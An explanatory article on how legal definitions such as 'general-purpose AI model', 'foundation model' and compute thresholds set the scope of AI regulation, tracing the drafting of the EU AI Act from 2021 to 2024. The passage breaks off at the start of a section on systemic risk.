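# How labels such as "frontier", "catastrophic" and "general-purpose" set the boundaries of AI regulation

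## How a definition decides what a law covers

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) apply only to what their key terms describe. A rule about "frontier models" binds only companies that build a model fitting its definition of that term, and a duty to report a "catastrophic" accident applies only if the accident fits the definition of a catastrophe. Since 2021, lawmakers in Europe and the United States, and AI companies writing their own safety policies, have coined or borrowed many terms to set the scope of their rules, meaning the models, companies and harms the rules cover. Companies, researchers and campaigners have argued over single words and numbers in these definitions, because one added condition can exempt a developer from a law entirely.

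A legal definition can narrow a word's everyday meaning, widen it, or exclude particular things from it. The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, excludes from its definition of "general-purpose AI model" any model that a developer uses only for research or prototyping before putting it on the market. Where a statute doesn't define a word, courts in many countries use its ordinary meaning. Maas (2023), in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, warns that a judge may therefore read a phrase like "frontier AI" quite differently from the specialists who coined it.

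### Who writes the definition, and who can change it

A legislature writes a statutory definition into an act, while a government agency writes a regulatory definition into a rule, normally under powers that the legislature gave it. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, compares the two. Agencies can write in more detail, draw on specialists and amend their rules without a new legislative vote. Passing a statute takes far more political effort, but statutes have more democratic legitimacy and are harder to overturn in court. In many schemes, the legislature sets the outer boundary and an agency fills in the details. *Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) gives the example of the US pesticide statute, under which a "pest" includes any organism that the responsible official declares to be one.

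Agencies can update rules faster than legislatures can, but the process is still slow. A US agency must normally publish its proposal, take comments, answer them and then wait at least another 30 days before the new rule takes effect. Van Arsdale and Frazier cite estimates that this takes from six months to more than four years, with an average of 3.5 years at the Food and Drug Administration. Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that the computation used to train notable AI models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, it grows more than a hundredfold in 3.5 years. However, agencies can skip steps for "good cause", and Congress can order a faster procedure. One agency relied on the good-cause exception for decades to issue weekly limits on farm produce, because it could not predict the weather and the market a month ahead.

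Letting an agency change the number in a definition may not be enough to keep an AI law current, because the unit of measurement can also become obsolete. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a "high-performance computer" by its speed, starting at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon reached that speed, and officials had to revise the threshold six times within a decade, as Maas recounts. Eventually the unit became obsolete, and for several years the controls did little.

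American agencies also have less room to interpret statutes than they used to. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the doctrine under which judges accepted any reasonable agency reading of an ambiguous statute. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the change with a dispute about motors. In 2010 the Department of Energy interpreted "small electric motor" to include motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers challenged the inclusion of motors above 1 horsepower, and a court upheld the department's reading as reasonable. Today a court would probably choose between the two readings itself. A legislature that wants an agency to keep the definition of "frontier model" current is therefore safer giving it that power expressly. The EU's AI Act, for example, explicitly allows the European Commission, the EU's executive body, to amend the Act's numerical threshold.

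### What definitions are made of

Drafters have a fairly small stock of elements to choose from, and the elements differ most in when anyone can measure them.

| Element | Before training | After training | After release or after harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical inputs (computation, model size, data) | Developer can estimate them closely | Developer can calculate them from its records | Change only if someone trains the model further |
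| Capabilities | Forecasts only | Tests and benchmarks, open to dispute | Users may find abilities that the tests missed |
| Use (sector, number of users) | Intended use only | Intended use only | Actual uses and users |
| Developer (revenue, spending) | Company accounts and budgets | Company accounts | Company accounts, year by year |
| Harm (type and size) | Scenarios | Risk estimates that draw on tests | A count of deaths, injuries or losses |

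If a definition depends on a model's capabilities, a developer cannot know for certain that it applies until the model exists, which is too late for a rule about guarding the model against theft during training. A definition based on technical inputs avoids this problem because companies plan large training runs in detail and well in advance. Capabilities are closer to what lawmakers care about, but testing them involves judgment. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for instance, referred to "high levels of performance" at dangerous tasks, which requires someone to judge what counts as high.

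Revenue thresholds are meant to spare small firms. Revenue is easy to establish but has little to do with any particular model. Training-cost thresholds serve the same purpose, but Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years, so a threshold fixed in dollars exempts larger and larger models.

A law can use a harm threshold, such as a number of deaths, in rules about reporting accidents or in rules about preventing them. An investigator can count the deaths after an accident, but the scope of a prevention rule depends on someone's forecast of the deaths that might occur. The science behind such forecasts is weaker than the science of measuring AI capabilities, which is itself weak.

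A drafter could also define the category as whatever regulators are not yet familiar with. Under US chemicals law, the Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances already in manufacture, and any substance not on the list counts as new. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* considers the same approach for AI, with models leaving the "frontier" category as officials become familiar with them. Someone would still have to decide when a model has become familiar, and the criteria for that are hard to write down.

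Whether a definition joins its elements with "and" or "or" matters as much as the elements themselves. If a law covers models trained with more than a set amount of computation *or* with equivalent performance, it includes efficient models that reach that performance with less computation. If it covers only models above that amount *and* above a set training cost, it excludes cheaper models, however much computation they used. California's bill SB 1047 used an "or" of this kind in one 2024 draft and an "and" in its final version.

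### Models and systems

Some rules apply to AI models and others to AI systems. ChatGPT is a system, and GPT-3.5, which powered it in early 2023, is a model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews the academic and official literature and finds 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, compared with 43 of "AI model". Many of them are inconsistent about where the model ends and the system begins. The paper proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture that determines how to use them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects the parts. Under these definitions, an adapter that a developer trains and adds to a model is part of the model. Standing instructions to a chatbot, or a database that it searches, are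 part of the system. Filters that screen inputs or outputs can belong to either. Under the preamble to the AI Act, similarly, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

The boundary determines who has which duties. In a Chinese case about the companion app AlienChat, a court convicted the app's developers of producing obscene material. Sun and colleagues report that the court found that system-level components had drawn out the obscene output, so the underlying model was not at fault. The boundary also affects a law's scope. A developer who gives an existing model memory and software tools may make the whole system far more capable without changing the model's parameters, and a definition based only on how the model was made will not capture that change.

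### "Foundation model" and its rivals

Much of the current vocabulary dates from August 2021, when more than a hundred researchers at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation model". Their paper, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021), applied it to any model that learns from broad data, generally without human labelling, and that others can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Its examples included the language models BERT and GPT-3 and the image-and-text model CLIP. The researchers wanted a name for a change in how people build AI. Instead of training a separate model for each task, developers were adapting the same few models, so a flaw in one would pass into everything built on it.

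*Reflections on Foundation Models* (Bommasani and Liang, 2021) describes how a group chose the term "foundation model" over several weeks, with a tournament between candidates. The group found "large language model" too narrow because some of these models handle images or proteins. They also considered "general-purpose model", which is close to the term the EU later adopted, but rejected it because it did not convey that the model is unfinished and needs adapting. They preferred "foundation" to "foundational" because the latter might suggest that the models supply the principles of AI. They also noted that a foundation can be shaky, and they thought the existing ones were shaky in significant ways.

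A critic quoted by Tech Brew (2021) called the name "foundation model" a "rebrand" that separated large language models from earlier criticism of them. Bommasani and Liang acknowledged this risk, but argued that the new term made the earlier criticism more important, because so much now depended on these models.

The term "foundation model" had a drawback for lawmakers because it describes how people make and use a model, but not how large or dangerous it is. BERT, a modest model from 2018, qualifies as fully as the most powerful later models. Anyone who wanted to regulate only the most powerful models had to add a threshold or choose another term. Maas counted 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, including "strong AI", "superintelligence", "transformative AI" and "frontier AI". Some described the form of the technology, and others described how it might be developed, its effects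 on society or its dangerous abilities. Writers often used "foundation model", "generative AI" and "frontier AI" interchangeably. Legislators who began drafting in these years had no settled usage to copy.

### How to count training compute

Lawmakers have most often set thresholds based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single calculation such as a multiplication or an addition. This total is different from a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second.

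For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived it from what happens to each token, the word or fragment of a word that a model processes as one unit. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, or four. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

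training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) supplies the figures for a worked example. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports that training the model took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. An Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed, so the training would occupy 200,000 of these chips for a week. The total is above the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 and below the threshold of 10^26 in the 2023 US executive order. The same model was therefore presumed to be in the stricter category in the EU but fell below the reporting threshold in the US.

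Many recent models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which only part of the model works on any one token. When applying the formula to these models, the usual practice, which *UberWeb* (2026) follows, is to count only the active part. If a model has a trillion parameters and 50 billion are active, the result is a twentieth of what its full size would give. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main initial training run, because later fine-tuning usually added around 1 percent. For the most advanced models, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also count later training and the computation used to generate private synthetic data. The guidelines accept estimates within a margin of 30 percent.

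The disagreement over whether to count later training has grown more important. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training an early reasoning model to reason step by step took less than a tenth as much compute as its initial training run, but that the compute used for reasoning training was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months. Heim and Koessler's reason for leaving out later training depended on it using relatively little compute.

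### Proxies and their errors

Regulators use compute as a proxy for capability, which is harder to measure, and capability as a proxy for risk.

The links from training compute to capability and from capability to risk are both loose. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as compute rises. By their figures, ten times the compute, used efficiently, cuts the error by about 11 percent. Lower error usually brings better performance on useful tasks, but the improvement sometimes appears to come in jumps, and larger models have done worse on a few tasks. How much risk a capability creates depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, still call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

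A definition built on a loose proxy errs in two directions. It is over-inclusive when it covers things the law was not meant to regulate. The European Commission treats training compute above 10^23 FLOP, together with the ability to generate language, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. A model that only transcribes speech could easily pass that test, so the Commission allows exceptions and gives this case as an example.

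A definition is under-inclusive when it misses things the law is meant to cover. One based on training compute can miss capable models, because better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Such a definition can also miss models made by distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, because under the Commission's guidelines the compute used to train the large model need not count towards the small model's total.

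The parties bound by a rule can also exploit gaps in its wording. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty prohibited placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union was already developing a system that would carry warheads through space on a path short of a full orbit, and it deployed the system after the treaty. This complied with the treaty's wording but defeated much of its purpose. A rule based on compute is harder to evade in this way, because a developer who simply trains with less compute generally gets a weaker model.

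How much error is acceptable in a threshold depends on what the law requires of the companies it covers. If a company above the line must only notify a regulator and test its model, covering a few harmless models does little harm, and a low threshold makes sense. If it must withhold the model from sale, the same mistakes become serious. Heim and Koessler therefore want compute to be a first filter, with closer examination to decide which safeguards a model needs, and the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* adds that there must be a way to update the filter. Neither proposal helps with harms that arise mainly from use. An employer can discriminate with a hiring tool built on a very small model, and no compute threshold will separate that tool from a harmless one.

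## "General-purpose AI" in the drafting of the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2024

The European Commission published its first draft of the AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by use. It prohibited a few practices, placed heavy duties on "high-risk" systems and placed few or no duties on the rest. A system was high-risk if it served as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as machinery or medical devices, or if its purpose appeared on a list that included recruitment, credit scoring and policing. An employer's hiring tool was therefore high-risk regardless of the size of the model inside it.

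Most of this depended on a system's "intended purpose", meaning the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The Commission took the test from EU product-safety law, where it works well because the maker of a lift or a pacemaker knows what the product is for and can test it for that use before selling it.

GPT-3, which OpenAI had offered to outside developers since 2020, had no intended purpose of this kind. Customers used it to summarise, translate and answer questions, among other tasks. The Commission's proposal did not mention such versatile models, even to exempt them. Its definition of "AI system" was broad enough to include them, but the heavy duties began only when someone gave the software a listed purpose. If a firm built a tool for ranking job applicants on GPT-3, that firm, not OpenAI, had to manage the risks, vet the training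 data and keep the records.

### The Council's "general purpose AI system", 2021 and 2022

The proposal needed approval from both the elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments. Governments take six-month turns chairing the Council, and the chair drafts its compromise texts. Slovenia was chair in late 2021, and on 29 November it circulated *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), which added an Article 52a on "general purpose AI systems". Under this article, selling or using such a system would not by itself make the system subject to the Act. Anyone who put the system to a high-risk use, or built it into a product with a high-risk use, "with or without modifying it", would become the provider and take on the provider's duties.

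A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law, justified the exclusion by stating that these systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose", according to Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021). It described them as performing "generally applicable functions", such as speech recognition, video generation, question answering and translation. The proposal turned the gap in the Commission's draft into an express exemption. Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* interprets the exemption as removing all general-purpose systems from the law.

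One argument for the exemption is that a firm that turns a model into a recruitment tool knows who will use it and on whom, and can test it in that setting, while the model's maker cannot test it for every possible job. But some faults are in the model itself. Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle University, told the New Statesman that the Slovenian text had "dumped all the effort and liability on small downstream deployers". Edwards thought those firms probably had neither the legal right nor the technical ability to inspect the model or fix it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, argued for coverage in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) on the grounds that AI was progressing so fast that the Act had to be ready for changes in it.

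France took over the presidency in January 2022 and reversed course. Its text of 13 May, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), deleted Article 52a and was the first to define the term in the Act's articles. A general purpose AI system was one "intended by the provider to perform generally applicable functions". The definition gave much the same examples as before and included open-source systems. If the system "may be used" as a high-risk system or a component of one, its provider had to meet most of the high-risk requirements: risk management, data quality, technical documentation, instructions for users, accuracy and cybersecurity. The text left out automatic logging and human oversight, which depend more on the finished product.

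General-purpose AI had no specific intended purpose, so the drafters added a rule for interpreting the requirements for high-risk systems. Any mention of an intended purpose in those requirements "shall be understood as referring to possible use" in a high-risk system. Almost any capable language model could be used to rank job applicants, which is a high-risk use, so the rule brought nearly all of them into the Act.

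Two exceptions freed many providers from these duties. The first covered small and medium-sized companies, roughly those with fewer than 250 staff and no more than €50 million in turnover. The second covered larger providers that ruled out high-risk uses in their instructions, if they did so in good faith and did not have "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". This clause could be read so strictly that hardly any provider of a versatile model would qualify, since such models are easy to misuse, or so leniently that a sentence in the instructions would be enough. It also gave companies a reason not to investigate misuse, because they might find "sufficient reasons" and lose the exemption.

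During the negotiations, "general purpose" changed from describing the range of settings in which people use a system to describing the range of tasks a model can perform. Under both the Slovenian and the French wording, a system that did only one thing could qualify. A speech recogniser did, because hospitals, courts and call centres could all use it. Under the final Act, a model must be able to perform many different tasks, so one that only transcribes speech does not qualify.

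The Council settled its negotiating position, the general approach, on 6 December 2022, a few days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) accepted that certain high-risk requirements should apply to general purpose systems, but left the Commission to decide how in a later implementing act, after a consultation and a detailed impact assessment. A committee of member states supervises the Commission when it adopts implementing acts, and the Council's covering note explained that governments would therefore "keep the final say". Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* noted that earlier drafts by the Czech presidency, which succeeded the French one, already contained this idea.

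When ChatGPT appeared, the Council's text named general-purpose systems and provided for later rules on them, but companies could not tell from it what they would have to do. BusinessEurope, the European employers' federation, still objected that regulating general-purpose AI broadly "defies the logic of the risk-based approach". The objection is sound if risk comes only from use, but the French drafters had assumed that part of it comes from the model.

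### Parliament's "foundation model", June 2023

By spring 2023 the treatment of general-purpose AI was, in the words of Time, "one of the Act's most contentious points". That April the AI Now Institute, a policy research group in New York, published a brief backed by more than fifty researchers and organisations. They asked the EU to regulate general-purpose AI throughout its development, and they opposed any rule that would let developers avoid responsibility with a standard disclaimer, as the French exception might have.

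Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. It used the term "foundation model", which the Stanford researchers had coined two years earlier, and defined it as a model "trained on broad data at scale", "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A recital excluded models built for a narrower set of applications. Parliament kept "general purpose AI system" as a separate term for systems that people can adapt to uses "for which it was not intentionally and specifically designed". This wording closely resembles a definition that researchers, most of them at the Future of Life Institute, had proposed in 2022.

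The new duties, in Article 28b, applied to the foundation model itself, before anyone built a product on it. Its provider had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. It also had to use suitable data, test and document the model, and register it in an EU database. Providers of generative models also had to guard against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. The duties applied whether or not the model had a high-risk use, and open-source models were not exempt.

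Parliament's text therefore applied directly to OpenAI and Google, but also to universities and start-ups, because the definition contained no threshold of size or capability. The developer of a modest model that met the definition had the same basic duties as OpenAI had for GPT-4. The Council's position, by contrast, vaguely promised rules for systems and set no duties specific to models. Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn’t Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* attributes Parliament's approach to the political urgency that ChatGPT had created.

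OpenAI was lobbying on the Act's wording before ChatGPT existed. In a paper sent to EU officials in 2022, the company argued that GPT-3 was not itself a high-risk system, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. Time obtained this and other documents from the Commission in June 2023. According to Weatherbed, who covered the disclosure for The Verge, legislators had debated classing all general-purpose systems, including ChatGPT, as high-risk, and the text included some of the changes OpenAI wanted. Parliament did not adopt the blanket high-risk label. OpenAI's influence is hard to judge because other large companies had made similar requests. The company also did not get everything it might have wanted, since Parliament gave it duties that applied even without a high-risk label.

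### The dispute over self-regulation, November 2023

Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiate the final text of a law in meetings called trilogues. In October 2023 the Spanish presidency asked governments to consider possible "landing zones", or compromises, on foundation models. A note by the Council of the EU described these without proposing any wording. Negotiators discussed light duties for all foundation models and stricter ones for "very capable" models. This distinction would have addressed the complaint that Parliament's definition treated a student project the same way as GPT-4.

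France, Germany and Italy then rejected the plan. In a joint paper that November, they argued that risk comes from the application of AI systems, not from the technology itself, and that the Act should regulate applications. For foundation models they proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Developers would publish model cards, short documents describing a model's capabilities and limits, and would face no penalties at first. TNW (2023) reported that the three governments feared binding rules would impede innovation and hurt their own companies.

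Two of those companies, Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, were the best-known European developers of large language models, and both objected to the rules. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until 2022. The company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly that the Act had begun as a product-safety law and should remain one, with duties for those who sell applications. According to LAist, France wanted to help home-grown companies compete with big American rivals such as Microsoft, OpenAI's backer.

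The three governments had returned to the principle behind the Slovenian text of 2021, and the same objection applied. Far more European companies build products on models from elsewhere than train large models themselves, and a rule that exempts model developers leaves the companies using their models to answer for faults they cannot see. The governments' argument was stronger against Parliament's draft than against regulating models at all. Under that draft, a start-up with a small model faced duties out of proportion to any danger it posed, but a threshold could solve that problem without leaving OpenAI and Google to regulate themselves.

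In its note of 28 November, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the Spanish presidency observed that the Council and Parliament had the same concerns but had focused on "different parts of the AI value chain". It proposed merging their positions in a new term, "general-purpose AI model", which took "general-purpose" from the Council's approach and "model" from Parliament's. Such a model had to be "capable to competently perform a wide range of distinctive tasks". The presidency also chose a threshold above which the most capable models fell into a stricter category, "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk".

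France, Germany and Italy still did not support the presidency's approach three days before ambassadors were due to discuss the plan, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*. The final trilogue opened on 6 December and ended late on 8 December. It took 37 hours of negotiation, according to *The European AI Act is here!* (Breton, 2023), by Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the file.

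### From 10^26 to 10^25

Negotiators changed several parts of the definition in the last days. *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a draft dated 6 December, differs from the Spanish text of eight days earlier on points that decided which companies the stricter rules would apply to.

| Provision | Draft of 28 November 2023 | Draft of 6 December 2023 | Final Act |
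|---|---|---|---|
| "Significant generality" | Not required | Required | Required |
| Research and prototyping before release | Excluded | No exclusion in the definition | Excluded |
| Training compute that triggers the presumption | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^25 FLOP |
| At least 10,000 business users in the EU | Triggers a presumption of significant market impact | Absent from the classification rule | One criterion for designation by the Commission |
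| How the Commission can change the threshold | Implementing act | Delegated act | Delegated act |
| Duty to evaluate the model with standard methods | All general-purpose models | Models with systemic risk only | Models with systemic risk only |

The November threshold of 10^26 operations matched the one in the previous month's US executive order. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the compute presumption in the November draft would probably not have covered it. *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act*, Techzine's account of the Commission's press briefing after the deal, reports that officials chose 10^25 to include the important generative models. At the growth rate Heim and Koessler estimated, the tenfold difference between the two thresholds equals about 20 months of growth in training compute.

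The lower figure mattered to Mistral for longer than that. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) puts Mistral's models still below 10^26 on estimated compute in July 2026. If the November figure had been kept, the leading European developer would have fallen outside the compute presumption for at least two and a half years after the deal.

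The November draft had a second route into the stricter category, based on a model's market reach. It listed high-impact capabilities and significant market impact as separate criteria without saying whether a model had to meet both. But a provider had to notify the Commission if its model met either, which suggests that one was enough. On that reading, GPT-4 might have qualified through its 10,000 business customers. By 6 December this route was gone, so popularity would no longer place a model in the stricter category automatically. This suited the makers of widely used but less advanced models.

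The change from implementing to delegated acts shifted power between the institutions. With a delegated act, the Commission adopts the new rule, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council of the EU objects within a set period, normally three months. The Council had told governments that it wanted implementing acts, because these would involve member states more closely, but that it might have to give way to Parliament, as it then did on the compute threshold.

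Moving the evaluation duty helped smaller developers. The Spanish draft had required every provider of a general-purpose model to test it with state-of-the-art methods. After the move, most providers had only to document their models, inform the companies building on them, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data. *Here's how the EU will regulate AI tools like OpenAI's ChatGPT* (Deutsch, 2023) describes these as basic transparency requirements. France, Germany and Italy had not won self-regulation, but most of the developers they wanted to protect now had legal duties similar to the model cards in their paper.

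### How the final Act classifies a model

Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 and the Council in May, and it entered into force that August. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one with "significant generality" that can competently carry out "a wide range of distinct tasks" and that other companies can build into their own systems or applications, regardless of how its developer releases it. The definition mentions training on large amounts of data with self-supervision, in which a model learns from unlabelled material, but only as an example, so a model trained in another way can also qualify. Under a recital, a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data with self-supervision, should count as general.

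Article 51 moves a general-purpose AI model from the basic category to "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Evaluators can establish this with benchmarks and other technical tools. Because such tests are open to dispute, the law also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if the cumulative compute used to train it is greater than 10^25 FLOP, until its provider shows otherwise.

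The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will meet it. The second trigger was not in the Spanish draft and was added in the text of 6 December. It requires a company planning a very large training run to notify the Commission before the model exists.

The provider can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It must present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, the model does not present systemic risks. The provider might argue, for instance, that the model has a narrow set of abilities despite the compute used to train it. If the arguments do not persuade the Commission, the model stays in the stricter category.

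The Commission can also act on models below the threshold. On its own initiative, or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, it may designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced ones. Annex XIII lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data and the amount of training compute
- the kinds of input and output that the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences
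- its results on benchmarks, its autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use
- the number of registered users, with a presumption of high market impact at 10,000 business users in the EU

The reach test from the Spanish draft ended up among the Annex XIII criteria, which the Commission uses to designate models. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation if it has new reasons. The Commission can amend the criteria by delegated act, and can also amend the compute threshold this way to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware.

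Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Providers of free and open-source models are normally exempt from the documentation duties, but not if the model has systemic risk. Anyone can download Meta's largest Llama 3 model, but it is over the compute threshold and so is presumed to have systemic risk. Meta therefore gets no exemption from the documentation duties for it unless it rebuts that presumption.

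The definition of "systemic risk" also changed in the final stage. The 6 December draft defined it as a risk with a significant impact on the EU market because of the model's reach, "and with" actual or foreseeable negative effects on health, safety, security, rights or society. The final Act replaced "and with" with "or due to", so the impact can come from either the model's reach or these negative effects. A model with few users that could help someone make a weapon fits the final wording more easily. Both versions require the risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, which on its face excludes harms that any small model could cause. Yet the recital in the December draft Included discrimination and disinformation among its examples, along with weapons, cyberattacks and self-replicating models.

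The capability test and the compute presumption are in tension. According to a Commission explanation reproduced by IEU Monitoring (2024), systemic risks come from the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or from others with an equivalent impact. By that standard, models should leave the category as better ones overtake them. But the compute threshold of 10^25 is fixed unless the Commission raises it, so it catches more models each year, including some that are no longer close to the most advanced. The providers of those models must then argue, case by case, that they don't belong in the category.

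At the time, Techzine called the compute criterion "a very unclear principle" and noted that the Commission would not say which existing models exceeded it. Officials expected companies to work this out, because "they are best placed to make this assessment". That is true for total compute, since only the developer has the training records, but it makes the Commission depend on companies for the fact that triggers their own obligations. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* questioned whether classifying models by capability was still the risk-based approach that the Commission had proposed in 2021, and pointed to the uncertain state of benchmarking. The Act now classifies systems by their purpose, as in the first draft, and models by what they can do.

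### Why "general-purpose" prevailed

A Commission official explained the choice of term at the same briefing in December 2023. "In the future, we may have different technical approaches," the official said, "we were looking for a more general term." The official added that foundation models were one part of the wider category. According to TechCrunch's report, *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, legislators preferred "general purpose" to the industry's terms, "foundational" and "frontier", because they did not want to tie the law to one technology, such as the transformer design that most language models use. The Spanish presidency had also recommended "general-purpose AI model" as technology-neutral.

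The negotiations suggest that one reason for choosing "general-purpose" over "foundation model" was familiarity. Governments had been using "general purpose" since 2021 and had fought over "foundation model" for months, so the familiar adjective made it easier for them to accept Parliament's idea of regulating the model. The documents do not prove that this was decisive. Technical differences between the definitions explain less of the choice than they seem to, since neither definition mentions transformers. The most technical element of Parliament's definition was training on broad data at scale, and the final definition refers to something very similar, though only as an example.

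The Stanford group objected to "general-purpose" because it does not suggest an unfinished model, but that was an advantage for the Act. OpenAI offers the public models that need no adapting, and a company could have argued that a finished product was not a "foundation" for anything. "Frontier" would have been too narrow, since it suggests only the few most advanced models and Parliament wanted some duties to apply to all general-purpose models. The Act still uses the idea behind "frontier" in its definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares each model with the best of its time.

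The closest scholarly study of these terms comes from the Commission's own research service, the Joint Research Centre, and was co-written by Gabriele Mazzini, who had led the drafting of the original proposal. In it, Fernandez Llorca, Gomez and colleagues compared "AI system", "general purpose AI system", "foundation model" and "generative AI" in the Commission's, Council's and Parliament's versions of the Act before the final agreement. They concluded that a foundation model is best defined by its general-purpose capabilities, measured with standardised evaluations. They warned against equating generative AI with foundation models, because some generative systems do not use them. They also thought the Act hardly needed "generative AI" as a separate term, since a definition of "AI system" that lists "content" among its outputs already includes it.

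As Fernandez Llorca and colleagues recommended, the final text defines the model by its general capabilities, but it does not prescribe the standard evaluation they also wanted. Article 3(63) does not specify how many tasks make a "wide range", how different they must be to count as "distinct", or how well a model must do them to be competent. The recital's figure of a billion parameters is only indicative, and it measures size rather than generality. The legislators left those questions to the Commission's later guidelines.

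Other countries have been slow to copy the definition. Schwab and colleagues trace "general-purpose AI" as a regulatory concept to the AI Act, but find that three-quarters of the binding instruments in the twenty jurisdictions they studied do not define it. Most existing definitions are in guidance and strategy papers, which are not binding. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

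## "Systemic risk" in the EU's guidelines and code of practice, 2025 and 2026

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" but does not list those risks. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" and has "a significant impact on the Union market" because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The risk must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from a model to the products that other companies build on it.

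On its face, this definition could cover many kinds of harm. If thousands of employers used hiring tools built on one biased model, the bias would affect a fundamental right and spread through the value chain. A model that leaked personal data or gave false medical advice to millions of people might also qualify. Recital 110 of the Act lists harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy among its examples. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) traces the recital to the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, a voluntary code that the G7 governments agreed in 2023. Caroli had worked on the Act as a European Parliament staff member.

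The words "specific to" mainly determine how many of these harms count. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, consider three readings. The strictest counts a type of risk only if weaker models do not pose it at all. That would exclude nearly everything, since older models can also help with cyberattacks and disinformation. The loosest counts a risk if it comes from any ability that the most advanced models have, even one that weaker models share, such as writing text, so large-scale discrimination would qualify. The middle reading counts a risk if the most advanced models make it significantly more likely or more severe than weaker models do. Hacker and colleagues would prefer the loosest reading but conclude that the middle one prevails, partly because the Commission's guidelines treat high-impact capabilities as particular to the most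 advanced models.

### From six compulsory risks to four

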